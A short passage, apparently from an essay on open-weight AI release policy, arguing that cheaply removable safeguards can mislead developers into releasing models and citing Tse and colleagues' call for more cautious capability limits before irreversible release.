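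That second risk is the more serious objection to modest barriers. A safeguard that costs $80 to remove does little harm by itself, but it can do great harm if a developer treats it as a reason to release a model they would otherwise have kept private. Because a developer can't take back a release, Tse and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to set more cautious limits on dangerous capabilities before release. By that standard, a developer who expects a safeguard to last a year should ask whether the model would still be safe in the second year, when anyone can download a copy without the safeguard.
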